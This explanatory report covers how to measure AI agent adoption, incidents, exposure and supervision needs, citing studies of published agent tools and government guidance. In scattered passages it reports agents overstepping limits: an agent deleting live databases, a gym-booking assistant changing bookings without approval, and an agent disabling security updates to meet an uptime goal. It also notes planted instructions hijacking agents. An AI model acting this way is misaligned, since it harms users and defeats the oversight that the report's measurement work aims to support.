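# Indicators and thresholds for judging when the adoption of AI agents signals concerning risk

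## AI agents, incidents and thresholds: the basic ideas

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, sending messages or making payments. Software developers were the first to use agents in large numbers, and workers in many other occupations took them up during 2026. Most of this activity is routine, but some of it has done damage. Regulators, companies and members of the public therefore have reason to ask when the spread of agents becomes a concern. Answering that requires measuring how much agents do, how often they go wrong and how closely people supervise them. It also requires deciding in advance which results would be bad enough to act on.

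### What an AI agent is

Today's agents consist of a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which produces text in response to text), some form of memory and a set of tools. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study of 177,000 published agent tools, describes a tool as a function that the agent can call to access, analyse or modify something outside itself. Each use of a tool is a *tool call*, the smallest unit of agent activity that analysts commonly count.

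Suppose a small company's online shop has slowed down and an engineer wants help. If she pastes an error message into a chatbot, it suggests clearing out an old database table and gives her the command. The command won't run unless she runs it, so she has a chance to notice that it names the table of live orders and decide against it. If she gives the same request to a coding agent, the agent opens the log files (one tool call), lists the tables in the database (a second) and runs the deletion command (a third). If it picks the wrong table, it deletes the live orders before she has seen the command.

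The language model may be the same in both cases and may make the same mistake, but the agent's mistake affects the database because the agent has a tool that can change it. Stein cites agents in commercial use that deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records, and attributes these events to tools that can take irreversible actions.

Stein sorts tools by their direct effect. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and *action tools* change something outside the agent. In the engineer's case, the first two calls used perception tools and only the third used an action tool. A faulty agent with only reasoning tools can still deceive its user, but it cannot itself act. Perception tools also pose a risk, because an agent that reads the open web is more likely to come across instructions that an attacker has planted, though it needs an action tool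 to carry them out.

An agent's *autonomy* is how far it works without human direction or approval. This is separate from the tools it has, and depends on how people configure it. For example, Claude Code, the coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has a mode that skips requests for permission. Two companies can therefore run the same agent with the same tools, one with an engineer approving every command and the other with nobody watching.

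The line between chatbots and agents is blurry in practice. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, distinguishes them by how people use them. People ask a chatbot questions and get responses, while they delegate multi-step tasks to an agent, which carries them out by inspecting files, running commands and creating or modifying documents. But a single product can do both. ChatGPT, for example, can access a user's Google Drive once the user turns on the right tool, so changing a setting can make a chatbot more like an agent.

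### Incidents and exposure

An *incident* is an event in which an agent caused harm, acted against the instructions or limits people had set for it, or both. If an engineer tells an agent to delete a table that the company turns out to need, the deletion is an incident even though the agent obeyed. It is also an incident if the agent changes a record after being told to leave the database alone, even if it then reverses the change and does no lasting harm.

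A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not, either because someone or something stopped it or by luck. A permission check might block the deletion, or the table might prove to be an unused copy. The two categories overlap when an agent breaks an instruction but does no damage. Whoever keeps the count has to treat such cases the same way each time, or the totals for different months will not be comparable.

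Reported loss-of-control incidents have been rising, so the term needs to be used carefully. In its full sense, *loss of control* means AI systems operating outside human control. Researchers also use it for less serious cases, in which a system acts against its user's instructions. This wider use can include a coding agent that changes a file its user asked it to leave alone.

*Exposure* is the amount of agent activity in which an incident could have happened. The unit might be sessions, tool calls or transactions. Road safety works the same way, with distance as the unit: California requires companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to report collisions, and the state also has records of the miles the cars drove autonomously, so an analyst can divide one by the other. For agents the *incident rate* is

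incident rate = incidents / exposure

and the answer only means something with its unit attached, as in "two incidents per million tool calls".

A count of AI incidents is hard to interpret unless it is divided by exposure. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, define risk as a joint measure of likelihood and severity, and they argue that incident databases cannot measure it on their own. A raw count can rise because harm occurs more often per unit of exposure, because people use the systems more, or because people notice and report harm more readily.

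### Two questions about risk

The readings can diverge widely. Suppose a company triples its use of agents from one quarter to the next and its incidents double, at an average cost of $10,000 each.

| | First quarter | Second quarter | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents in use | 1,000 | 3,000 | tripled |
| Tool calls | 10 million | 30 million | tripled |
| Incidents | 20 | 40 | doubled |
| Incidents per million tool calls | 2.0 | 1.33 | down by a third |
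| Total loss | $200,000 | $400,000 | doubled |

A manager who looks only at the number of agents would conclude that the danger has tripled. One who looks only at incidents would say it has doubled, and one who looks only at the rate would report an improvement. The arithmetic behind the table is

total harm = exposure × incident rate × average harm per incident

which here gives 3 × 2/3 × 1 = 2. With use tripling, the rate would have had to fall to a third of its old level, about 0.67 per million, just to keep the total loss where it was.

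Whether each agent action is getting more dangerous is a separate question from whether total harm is growing, and the two can have opposite answers. In the invented company, total harm is growing even though each action is no more dangerous than before.

The first answer depends on the severity of incidents as well as their rate. Suppose the average incident in the second quarter cost $20,000, perhaps because the company had started letting agents handle payments. The incident rate would still have fallen by a third, but the expected loss per tool call would have risen from 2 cents to about 2.7 cents, so the average action would have become more dangerous.

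Changes in reporting can distort both the total and the rate. If staff noticed only half of the incidents in the first quarter and all of them in the second, the real number was 40 in both quarters. Total harm was flat, and the true rate fell by two thirds, from 4 per million to 1.33.

Rising risk per action and rising total harm call for different remedies, so they need to be considered separately. When the risk per action rises, something has changed in the agents, the jobs people give them or the supervision, and a company can look for the cause and perhaps withdraw a tool. Total harm can grow even while every agent gets safer. In that case the remedy has to address the scale of use, through slower expansion, more insurance or more people to repair the damage.

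Other harms exist only at scale. Stein's examples are agents flooding emergency phone lines meant for human callers, and many financial agents withdrawing money at the same moment. Each call or withdrawal might be harmless by itself, so an incident rate would give little or no warning. Stein adds that these structural risks are still mostly theoretical. Even so, they are a reason to track the volume of agent activity itself, and not only as the denominator of an incident rate.

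### Indicators, thresholds and the oversight gap

An *indicator* is a quantity that someone tracks over time because they think it bears on risk. Examples include the incident rate, the number of tool calls, the share of those calls that use action tools, and the number of near misses. Interpreting an indicator requires a *baseline*, the normal level against which to judge a change. For example, forty incidents in a quarter is alarming if the usual number is five but reassuring if it is two hundred.

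A *threshold* is a value of an indicator, or a kind of event, that someone fixes in advance and that triggers a stated response. One example is a rule that if incidents exceed three per million tool calls in any month, a person must approve every deletion until the rate falls again. Saying only that such a rate is worrying is an opinion rather than a threshold, because it states no response. The response can be milder, such as a meeting of people who know the system and can judge whether the change is real. Abraham and colleagues favour this kind of expert judgement over automatic triggers based on counts.

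The second type of threshold is a kind of event. Some events, such as the serious agent incidents of summer 2026, are grave enough that nobody should wait to measure how often they happen before acting. For example, a company might decide to stop all agents with database access if an agent deletes customer data even once, whatever the quarter's average.

Any threshold will sometimes produce a *false alarm*, meaning that it is crossed when the underlying risk has not risen. In the invented company, the rule "act when incidents double" would have produced one if the doubling had come entirely from better reporting.

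The *oversight gap* is the difference between the supervision that agents' actions need and the supervision they get. If a company's policy is that a person approves every deletion, and people approved only 350 of the 500 deletions agents made last month, the gap is 150 deletions, or 30%. The gap is useful as an indicator because it can rise before any incidents occur. Johnston and colleagues found that more than 10% of the users of Codex, OpenAI's coding and work agent, manage three or more agents at once at some point each week, which leaves them less attention for each agent. The difficulty is deciding how much supervision an action needs.

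### Who acts on an indicator

The developer of an agent, the organisation that deploys it, a regulator and a member of the public can all act on the same evidence, but they can observe different things and take different actions. A threshold that suits one can therefore be useless to another.

At a rate of two incidents per million tool calls, a developer whose agents make 10 billion tool calls a quarter should expect 20,000 incidents. A 10% rise would add 2,000, too many to put down to chance. If the developer hears about these incidents, it can set a threshold on quite a small change in the rate. It also has a strong reason to do so. Many agents run on the same underlying model, as Stein points out, and a fault in that model passes to all of them. The developer is the one who can correct the model or hold back a release.

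A firm that makes 50,000 tool calls a quarter should expect one incident every two and a half years. Its incident rate will be zero in most quarters and ten times the average in a quarter with one incident, so the rate is of little use to its managers. Thresholds on particular events, near misses and the share of risky actions that nobody approved are more useful, and the firm can find all of these in its own records. It can respond at once by removing a tool or requiring approval.

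Regulators care about totals across many firms, and about many firms depending on the same few systems, but they rarely hold the logs of agents' activity. Stein's method of tracking published tools was part of a trial monitoring project with the UK government's financial authorities, who could use it to follow the growth of tools that let agents make financial transactions. A regulator in that position might reasonably set a threshold on exposure, and question banks when agents' payments reach a certain volume, before any loss has occurred.

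The public mostly has news reports to judge by. Abraham and colleagues give an example of what can happen to such reports in the related field of deepfakes. A blog post from the AI Incident Database, which collects media accounts of AI failures, stated that fraud with deepfakes had become "a default business model". Four days later, a *Guardian* headline attributed a similar claim to a "study". A count of alarming stories is of little help to someone deciding whether to let an agent into their email or bank account. A sensible personal threshold would be based on a rate with its unit, or on one well-documented event involving the product they plan to use.

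### How widely people use AI and agents in late 2026

*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported in December that 25.0% of US business establishments use AI, according to the latest Census Bureau figure. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* tracking page shows that 16% of US employees used AI at work daily in August 2026, 32% at least a few times a week and 53% at least a few times a year. For agents specifically, McKinsey's annual survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share among smaller organisations stayed at 22%.

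Estimates of AI adoption vary widely depending on what is counted. The Federal Reserve (2026) compared surveys from late 2025. One found that 18% of firms had adopted AI. Another put adoption at 78% by weighting firms by employment, which approximates the share of workers whose employer has adopted AI. A third found that 41% of the labour force used generative AI. Anyone setting a threshold for "adoption" therefore has to specify which measure it uses.

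Changes in a survey's wording can also affect whether a threshold is crossed. The Census Bureau asked businesses whether they used AI in producing goods or services until November 2025, when it broadened the question to cover any business function. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) shows that about 12% of firms with 250 or more employees answered yes in September 2025, and about 30% by February 2026. That rise would have crossed a 20% threshold, probably largely because of the new question. Growth has been steadier under the broader wording. *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026) put overall use between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026. The wording changed again on 19 October 2026, when the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" to comply with an executive order.

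None of these AI figures can serve as a measure of agent use. The Census question covered everything from machine learning to voice recognition, and Stein notes that user surveys often fail to separate agents from plain language models. Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* reports that in the second quarter of 2026, 51% of employees who use AI told Gallup they use it for writing and editing, and 49% for search or research. Coding assistance and automation, the uses closest to what agents do, were each named by 16%.

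Agent use is also growing much faster than AI use overall. *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (OpenAI, 2026) reported more than 5 million weekly Codex users in early June. By late August, *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet Huxiu, reported about 20 million users for OpenAI's coding and work agents, though that count may include ChatGPT Work, which the June figure excluded. Both figures count people and don't show how many agents each person runs, how many tool calls those agents make, or how many of those calls change anything.

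## Deciding which agents need close supervision

People cannot approve every action agents take, even within one large company. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts this and recommends that people step in at set points that depend on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. An organisation therefore has to decide which agents need a person's approval before they act and which it can check afterwards.

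### The properties that matter

Six properties bear on whether an agent needs close supervision: how much it does without asking, what its tools let it do, how open its environment is, how much harm a mistake would cause, whether anyone could undo the mistake, and how many people or systems it would affect.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's technology regulator IMDA, separates factors that make a mistake more likely from factors that make it worse. Autonomy makes mistakes more likely, because an agent that chooses its own steps is less predictable than one that follows a written procedure. Taking more steps between checks also makes an error more likely before anyone looks. If one step in 1,000 goes wrong at random, the chance of an error between checks is about 0.5% for an agent that takes 5 steps and about 18% for one that takes 200.

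How much damage an agent's error can do depends on its tools. An agent without action tools can't corrupt a database, though it may still leak what it reads. Stein distinguishes tools for constrained environments, such as a tool that only transfers cryptocurrency, from tools for unconstrained environments, such as a web browser. Tools for unconstrained environments increase the risk from planted instructions because they give the agent more ways to carry them out.

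Stakes are harder to score. Stein used a US survey that asks workers how much their decisions affect other people or their employer's money and reputation, and gave each tool the score of the occupation it supports. This method is practical for thousands of tools but too coarse for a single agent. Stein notes that tools for high-stakes occupations usually handle the lower-stakes tasks. Medical tools, for example, process images but don't authorise prescriptions. A company sorting its own agents should score each one by the worst action it could take, regardless of the occupation it supports.

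IMDA illustrates reversibility by contrasting an agent that schedules meetings, which are easy to reschedule, with one that emails people outside the organisation. Some actions, such as sales, are hard to reverse because they create an obligation. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) ranks agents by autonomy, reversibility and reach together. Under this ranking, an agent that makes irreversible external payments with little review belongs in a different tier from one that drafts internal memos, even if both run on the same model.

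### Five levels of autonomy

Autonomy is often the easiest of these properties to change. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay by Feng and colleagues for the Knight First Amendment Institute, defines five levels by the user's role. Here is how each level applies to the engineer with the slow online shop.

| Level | User's role | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | She directs the work. The agent helps when asked and runs nothing she hasn't approved. |
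| 2 | Collaborator | She and the agent divide the work, and she can take over its part at any time. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, asking for her views. She can request changes but may not be able to take over. |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks her only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential, such as deleting a table. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent deletes the table by itself. She can read its log, and her only control is an emergency off-switch. |

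The essay's central argument is that an agent's level of autonomy is a design choice, separate from its capability. It illustrates this by describing one research agent at all five levels, with the same model, tools and environment. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a weak one can do simple calculations unattended.

Others tie autonomy to capability. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of definitions and benchmarks, describes a scale by Morris and colleagues on which autonomy rises with capability, and finds that most evaluations of agents' autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. The essay's definition is more useful for decisions about supervision, because a benchmark score can't show whether a company has switched off its approval prompts. Autonomy and capability are still connected in practice, since people are more willing to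 let a capable agent work unsupervised.

A lower level doesn't guarantee a safer agent. In one of the essay's examples, a level 5 agent can earn money by itself and a level 4 agent can't, but the risks are similar if the level 4 agent needs only a simple approval from its user. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), which uses its own five-tier scale, adds that a well-built agent with a tested way of stopping safely may be less risky than one that depends on an unreliable human fallback. It therefore gives credit for human approval only when the approval log shows that people really reviewed the actions, not just because a setting requires approval.

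### Reading autonomy from code

A regulator or buyer may want to know how autonomous an agent is before letting it run. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) proposes judging this from the agent's orchestration code, the software that passes messages between the language model, the tools and the user. The paper tests the method on AutoGen, a popular open-source framework for building agents.

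Inspectors score five attributes as lower, middle or higher autonomy. Two concern impact: the actions the agent can take and the environment it runs in. The other three concern oversight: whether the interactions between agents follow a fixed course or have a limit, when the agents consult a person, and whether anyone can see what they are doing. Each score depends on settings in the code. For example, AutoGen's setting for human input has three values: "always" makes the agent seek input after every step, "terminate" lets it continue until someone tells it to stop, and "never" means it doesn't wait for anyone. Another setting determines whether code runs inside a container, which keeps the agent from directly altering the machine it runs on.

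Three researchers scored ten AutoGen applications this way. Eight could execute arbitrary code, and seven had access to both the internet and the local machine. Seven also got the highest autonomy score for human input. These proportions are weak evidence about agents in use today, because the researchers chose popular or notable applications built on one framework, and did so by early 2025.

In the test, the researchers agreed fairly well overall, scoring 0.64 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But they scored only 0.30 on the actions an agent can take, arguably the attribute that matters most for supervision. The full range of actions is hard to see from AutoGen's settings because developers can add their own tools or a second framework.

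The scores for human input also need careful interpretation. Two applications, Dream Team and GraphRAG, each had one sub-agent that involved a person and others that did not. Yet Dream Team got the highest autonomy score on this attribute and GraphRAG got the lowest.

Cihon and colleagues also found that most developers kept AutoGen's default settings. Composio, the exception, consistently overrode the default that keeps code inside a container. A framework's defaults are therefore worth checking, since one change to them could alter the supervision of many agents.

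An agent's code can't show how it behaves in a complex real environment, how users respond to its requests, or how its actions change the conditions it later works in. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes filling part of this gap with a test in which the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and a person then gives it more help in each round until it succeeds. This measures how little help the agent needs, which is closer to its capability than to its autonomy, the design choice the paper set out to isolate. For an agent already in use, the approval log is better evidence.

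### The security agencies' five kinds of risk

On 1 May 2026 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, released joint guidance with the US National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom (CISA, 2026). The guidance, which the Australian Signals Directorate published as *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), groups the risks of agents into five categories.

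- Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than its job requires, such as a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings. An attacker who takes over the agent gets the same access.
- Design and configuration risks come from a poor set-up. A system might check an agent's permissions once at start-up, for instance, and never again.
- Behaviour risks include agents reaching a goal in ways nobody intended. An agent told to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates to avoid restarts.
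- Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and outside services, which let one fault spread.
- Accountability risks arise when several agents contribute to a result and nobody can trace which one caused an error.

An organisation can check for excess privileges and poor configuration before an agent starts work. The other three risks are harder to find at that stage, so even a carefully chosen supervision tier is provisional.

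The guidance also advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. That would rule out many agents already in use, including most coding agents with access to live systems. For organisations that use agents for riskier tasks, it recommends classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and requiring human approval for actions where an error would be serious, such as deleting critical records. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when approval is necessary.

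### Sorting four agents

Four hypothetical agents serve as examples. A scheduler moves internal meetings, a coding agent can run commands on a company's live systems, a payment agent pays suppliers, and a medical-records agent reads patient files and writes summaries for doctors. The medical agent can't edit the files or send anything outside the hospital.

An agent needs close supervision if a single action could do serious harm that nobody can fully undo, and a person should approve such actions before the agent takes them. If no single action could do that, but the agent's errors could still do serious harm by going unnoticed, people should check its work before relying on it. For all other agents, people can review a sample of their work afterwards.

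| Agent | A bad but plausible mistake | Can anyone undo it? | Tier | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting scheduler | Moves a meeting to the wrong day | Yes, easily | Light | A manager reviews a sample of changes each month |
| Medical-records agent | Leaves an allergy out of a summary | Yes, if the doctor notices before treatment | Regular | The doctor checks the summary against the file, and the hospital reviews which files the agent opened |
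| Coding agent | Deletes live customer data | Perhaps only partly, from backups | Close | An engineer approves every change to live systems |
| Payment agent | Pays a fraudster | Often not | Close | A person authorises payments in a separate system |

The separate payment system follows a rule in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. If an action could cause irreversible harm larger than a firm can accept, the firm must either deny the agent permission to take it or route it through a separate path with its own authorisation, because detecting the harm afterwards is too late.

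The medical-records agent is the debatable case. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores agents from 1 to 3 on twelve properties and puts any agent with at least one 3 in the top tier. Access to regulated data earns a 3, so the medical agent would be in the top tier too. Under this rule, low scores elsewhere can't offset a dangerous property, but the rule separates agents poorly. Of the seven typical agents scored in the paper, four landed in the top tier and none in the lowest, and even a tool that only suggests code landed in the middle.

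A company can supervise an agent closely without approving everything it does. Suppose the payment agent makes 400 payments a week and each approval takes three minutes. Approving them all would take 20 hours. If only payments over $1,000 or to new suppliers need approval, and there are 40 of those, approvals take two hours. The other 360 payments could still total up to $360,000 a week, so the company also needs a cap on the daily total.

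Dayos, an automation company in an IMDA case study, sorts its own IT support agent's actions this way. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It doesn't act on the remaining 10%, which include security changes and releases to live systems. Under Dayos's rules, the coding agent above wouldn't have production access. The case study shows that a company can work this way, but it gives no error rates, so it's unclear whether Dayos sorted the actions correctly.

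### How the sorting goes wrong

Sorting agents by purpose fails when they have general-purpose tools. If the company gives its meeting scheduler a web browser to book outside venues, the agent may also be able to buy things, accept contracts and send data to strangers. It no longer belongs in the light tier, even though its purpose hasn't changed. Stein points out that a tool for transferring cryptocurrency has a clear risk profile, while a browser can download a necessary file or malware. The problem is growing because general-purpose tools have driven much of the recent rise in the use of action tools.

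In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to a case of this kind reported by ABC News. An AI assistant made unapproved changes in a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't reverse the change. Sorting agents by purpose would have put a gym-booking assistant in the tier with the least supervision.

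Sorting agents by type can also fail. Liu and colleagues placed their typical transaction agent in the middle tier, with the lowest scores for reversibility and authority to act. Yet full authority to execute transactions scores a 3 under their own guide, which would put many payment agents in the top tier. They acknowledge that scoring is subjective and advise assessing each system instead of relying on its type.

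A tier can also go out of date, because it applies only to the configuration that someone assessed. An engineer can add a tool or turn off permission prompts in a minute, while the tier on file stays the same. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* suggests certificates that state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate and become invalid when its model, prompts, tools or environment change. A company could similarly save the approved settings, compare them with the live ones every day, and reassess the agent's tier whenever they differ.

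That comparison would miss changes around the agent. In one of the joint guidance's scenarios, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at the start. Other agents gradually come to rely on its output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool the agent uses, and can change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert. The agent's settings might have been the same throughout. Agents with broad access therefore need regular reviews even when nobody has changed them.

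## Measuring how much agents are used and what they can do

Comparing agents, or finding out whether a rise in incidents means that they are getting worse, requires measuring exposure, which is the number of chances they have to make a mistake. Two payment agents can belong in the same supervision tier even if one makes ten payments a month and the other makes ten thousand, giving it a thousand times as many chances to pay the wrong person.

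### Choosing a unit of exposure

Analysts can measure agent use by counting users, sessions, tool calls, transactions or hours of unattended work, when nobody approves or watches the agent's steps. Different organisations hold the data for each measure.

| Unit | Who has the figures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Developers of agents; surveys give estimates | How many agents each person runs, and how much those agents do |
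| Sessions | Developers, and organisations that deploy agents | Length: one session may involve two tool calls and another two thousand |
| Tool calls | Deploying organisations, from their logs; developers, for agents that run on their systems | What the call did: reading a file and deleting one both count as one call |
| Hours of unattended work | The same organisations, if their logs record times and approvals | Pace: an agent can spend an hour waiting, or making 500 changes |
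| Transactions | Banks, payment companies and exchanges | Whether an agent or a person made each one, and any harm that involves no transaction |

A good measure of agent use rises when the opportunities for a particular kind of harm rise, and otherwise stays the same. The number of tool calls often changes for other reasons. Suppose a payment agent makes 1,600 payments in a month, using 8,000 tool calls, and sends four of the payments to the wrong account. Its developer then makes it look up every invoice twice, which doubles the tool calls but prevents no errors. If the next month has the same number of payments and errors, errors per 1,000 tool calls fall from 0.5 to 0.25, while errors per 1,000 payments stay at 2.5. A manager who watches only the rate per tool call would wrongly report that the agent had improved.

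The right unit also depends on the incident. The same agent might obey instructions that an attacker has hidden in an invoice, and its exposure to that danger is the number of outside documents it reads. A company worried about both problems has to count both payments and documents. For a coding agent that might delete data, calls to action tools are a better denominator than all tool calls, because calls that only read files can't delete anything.

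The number of hours agents work unattended is a suitable indicator for harm that builds up until somebody checks, such as an agent emailing the wrong customers all night. Measuring those hours requires detailed logs, which Anthropic had for its study of how autonomously people let its agents work.

The choice of unit can change what people appear to use agents for. Stein compares earlier studies that used different units. On OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers reach many companies' models, programming accounted for 58% of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. On Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, computing work accounted for 30% of queries. Some of the gap arises because different people use the two products. But counting tokens also gives more weight to long jobs, and programming jobs are long. This weighting also makes token counts a poor measure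 of danger, since an agent needs only a handful of tokens to delete a database.

### Where the figures come from

An organisation that deploys agents can log everything its own agents do, but not what other organisations' agents do. A model's developer can count activity across thousands of customers, although Stein thinks developers probably don't monitor the highest-stakes uses. Regulators can require firms to answer detailed questions, but the answers arrive late. Anyone can look at the tools that developers publish for agents and at what companies announce on their websites.

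Published tools are incomplete evidence, but they appear early. A tool that gives agents a Coinbase cryptocurrency wallet appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub in January 2025 and had an official version by April. Companies announced agent wallets on their websites in mid-2025, and surveys of regulated firms had still not recorded them when Stein wrote in 2026. Similarly, an unofficial tool for Google Calendar appeared in December 2024, four months before Anthropic built one into its chatbot and eight months before OpenAI did.

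Stein therefore recommends published tools for early scanning, when a regulator doesn't yet know which uses to ask about, and interviews, surveys and usage logs for a closer look at what the scan finds.

### Counting 177,436 tools

The study relies on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the most common open standard for connecting agents to tools. The UK government's AI Security Institute, where Stein works, compares MCP to a universal plug. A developer writes a small program, called an MCP server, that lets any compatible agent use a calendar, a wallet or a web browser. One server usually offers several tools.

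To find the servers, Stein searched GitHub for projects that mentioned "mcp server" and had at least one star, a mark of approval from another user. He added servers from Smithery, a large registry, and checked the collection against two popular lists. This produced 73,338 candidates. He removed duplicates and projects without stars, then used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to remove those that were only documentation or unrelated code. That left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools.

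The same model then labelled each tool as perception, reasoning or action, and each server as general-purpose if it gave access to an unconstrained environment and narrow-purpose otherwise. It also matched each tool to a task in the US Labor Department's catalogue of occupations. The catalogue has 18,796 tasks, too many for the model to process at once, so the model first chose one of 12 broad areas, then a group of tasks within that area, and finally a task within that group.

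People with master's or doctoral degrees in machine learning checked the labels by classifying samples of 100 servers or tools without seeing the model's answers. Some earlier studies instead showed people the model's label and asked whether it was acceptable, which makes agreement more likely.

| What the model judged | Agreement with the human raters | Agreement corrected for chance (0 = chance, 1 = perfect) |
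|---|---|---|
| Whether a tool perceives, reasons or acts | 81% | 0.7 |
| Whether a server is general-purpose or narrow-purpose | 72% | 0.3 |
| Which broad area of work a server supports | 78% | 0.32 |
| How far a server can make payments by itself | 83% | 0.42 |

About two thirds of the servers are for software work, so raters would often agree on the area of work by chance. The scores that correct for chance agreement are therefore more informative. By those scores, the distinction between perception, reasoning and action is fairly reliable, but the one between general and narrow purposes is not very reliable.

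A published tool may have no users, so Stein used monthly downloads from NPM and PyPI, the standard public registries for JavaScript and Python software, as a proxy for use. Only 3,854 of the servers, about a fifth, had download figures, and those servers offered 42,498 tools.

### What the tools let agents do

Between November 2024 and February 2026, the share of downloads that went to action tools rose from 27% to 65%. Among servers from registered companies, it rose from 21% to 71%, so hobbyists don't account for the change. The share of general-purpose tools rose from 41% to 50%. The two trends overlap heavily, since 94% of downloads of general-purpose servers involved tools that can act. Most of the recent growth came from tools that let an agent operate a browser or a computer as a person would.

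Software and other IT work accounted for 67% of the tools and about 90% of server downloads. Finance, business management and customer service made up 18% of the tools but only about 5% of downloads. Developers had evidently built many tools for office work that few people were installing.

Each tool type's share of downloads shows the mix of tools but not the volume. Total downloads rose from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026. Even if action tools had made up half of the downloads in January 2025, their downloads would have grown from 40,000 to about 9 million, more than 200-fold. A regulator who tracked only their share would have seen it rise by less than 40 percentage points over the whole study. Downloads of perception tools also grew greatly, although their share fell.

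AI agents also helped to write many of these tools. The share of new servers with signs of AI assistance in their first month rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. These signs included lines in the project's history naming an AI co-author, settings files for a coding agent, and contributions from known AI accounts. This matters for exposure because the supply of tools now depends less on how fast people can write code.

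The true share is probably higher than 62%, since anyone can copy code from a chatbot without leaving a trace. Stein also ran a commercial AI-text detector on the documentation of 197 projects. It flagged 85, of which his method had identified only 24, though AI use in documentation doesn't always mean AI use in code. The growth in the share is harder to judge than its level, because coding agents such as Claude Code add the co-author line automatically. Some of the increase may come from developers switching to these agents from chatbots, which leave no signature.

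### What downloads leave out

Download counts measure installations rather than tool calls. A company that builds a fresh virtual machine for each of its 100 coding jobs a day, and installs a browser server on each machine, would add 3,000 downloads a month. A company that installs the same server once would add a single download, even if its agent makes 10,000 calls a day with it. The counts also leave out servers that run remotely, including the ready-made connectors in chatbots such as Claude, and copies from private stores. Stein warns that the counts may mostly show what developers are trying out, not what businesses use every day.

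He compared the downloads with figures from Smithery, which counts uses and covers some remote servers. IT tools made up about 80% of uses there and 90% of downloads, so both measures were weighted towards developers.

Stein also assumed that each download of a server was one use of every tool on it, because the registries only count downloads of whole servers. If a file server has three tools that read and seven that write, each download adds three uses of perception tools and seven of action tools, even if the agent only ever reads. Servers that control a browser can offer many separate tools for clicking and typing, so some of the rise to 65% may come from how popular servers package their tools. The upward trend is still credible, because an agent that only needed to read would have little use for most clicking and typing tools.

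Downloads are also concentrated in a few servers. The 13 most popular on NPM received 79% of its downloads, and the 13 most popular on PyPI received 43%. Mislabeling even one of them could noticeably change a trend, and the general-purpose label is the least reliable. Anyone repeating the study could fix this with little effort by having several people check the top 13 servers on each registry by hand and letting the model label the rest.

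The lack of data on private tools is a bigger problem, and more checking can't fix it. A bank that connects an agent to its own payment system has no reason to publish the connection, so the most consequential tools may be the hardest to observe. The study also recorded each server's tools only once, in October 2025 or February 2026, so it would have missed any that a developer added later.

An inventory of tools reveals less about any one sector as agents do more of their work through general-purpose tools such as browsers, because an agent using a browser might be reading the news, filing a tax return or moving money. Stein suggests also tracking "skills", written instructions that tell an agent how to carry out a particular workflow, because people publish these too and they are more specific than the tools. But tracking skills would also fail if agents came to write their own tools and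 instructions as needed.

### Payments

The study used payments to test whether this kind of monitoring could help a regulator. The number of public servers with payment tools rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, doubling about five times.

Payment servers increased about 34-fold, while the total number of published tools increased about 36-fold over the same months. The comparison is rough because one figure counts servers and the other counts tools, but it suggests that payments grew about as fast as everything else. The count of 1,578 payment servers is relevant to a regulator concerned about the total number of agents able to move money. Payment servers as a share of all servers would better show whether developers are turning towards payments in particular, and there is little sign that this share has changed.

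What the servers can do with money matters more than how many there are. Stein had the model score each from 0 to 4:

- 0: no payment functions
- 1: can only view information, such as past payments
- 2: can create a payment request or link, but can't carry it out
- 3: can pay through another company, such as Stripe or PayPal
- 4: can pay directly, for example by sending cryptocurrency from a wallet whose key it already holds

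A move from level 3 to level 4 would concern a regulator even if the number of servers stayed the same. A payment company can refuse a suspicious transaction or help reverse it, but a cryptocurrency transfer usually can't be blocked or reversed in this way. Stein finds a trend towards tools for direct cryptocurrency payments.

The count of 1,578 servers includes only those that advertise payments. The scoring instructions give a score of 0 to Desktop Commander, a server that lets an agent run any command on a computer, because it isn't a payment product. Yet an agent that can operate a computer may be able to log in to a bank's website and send a transfer.

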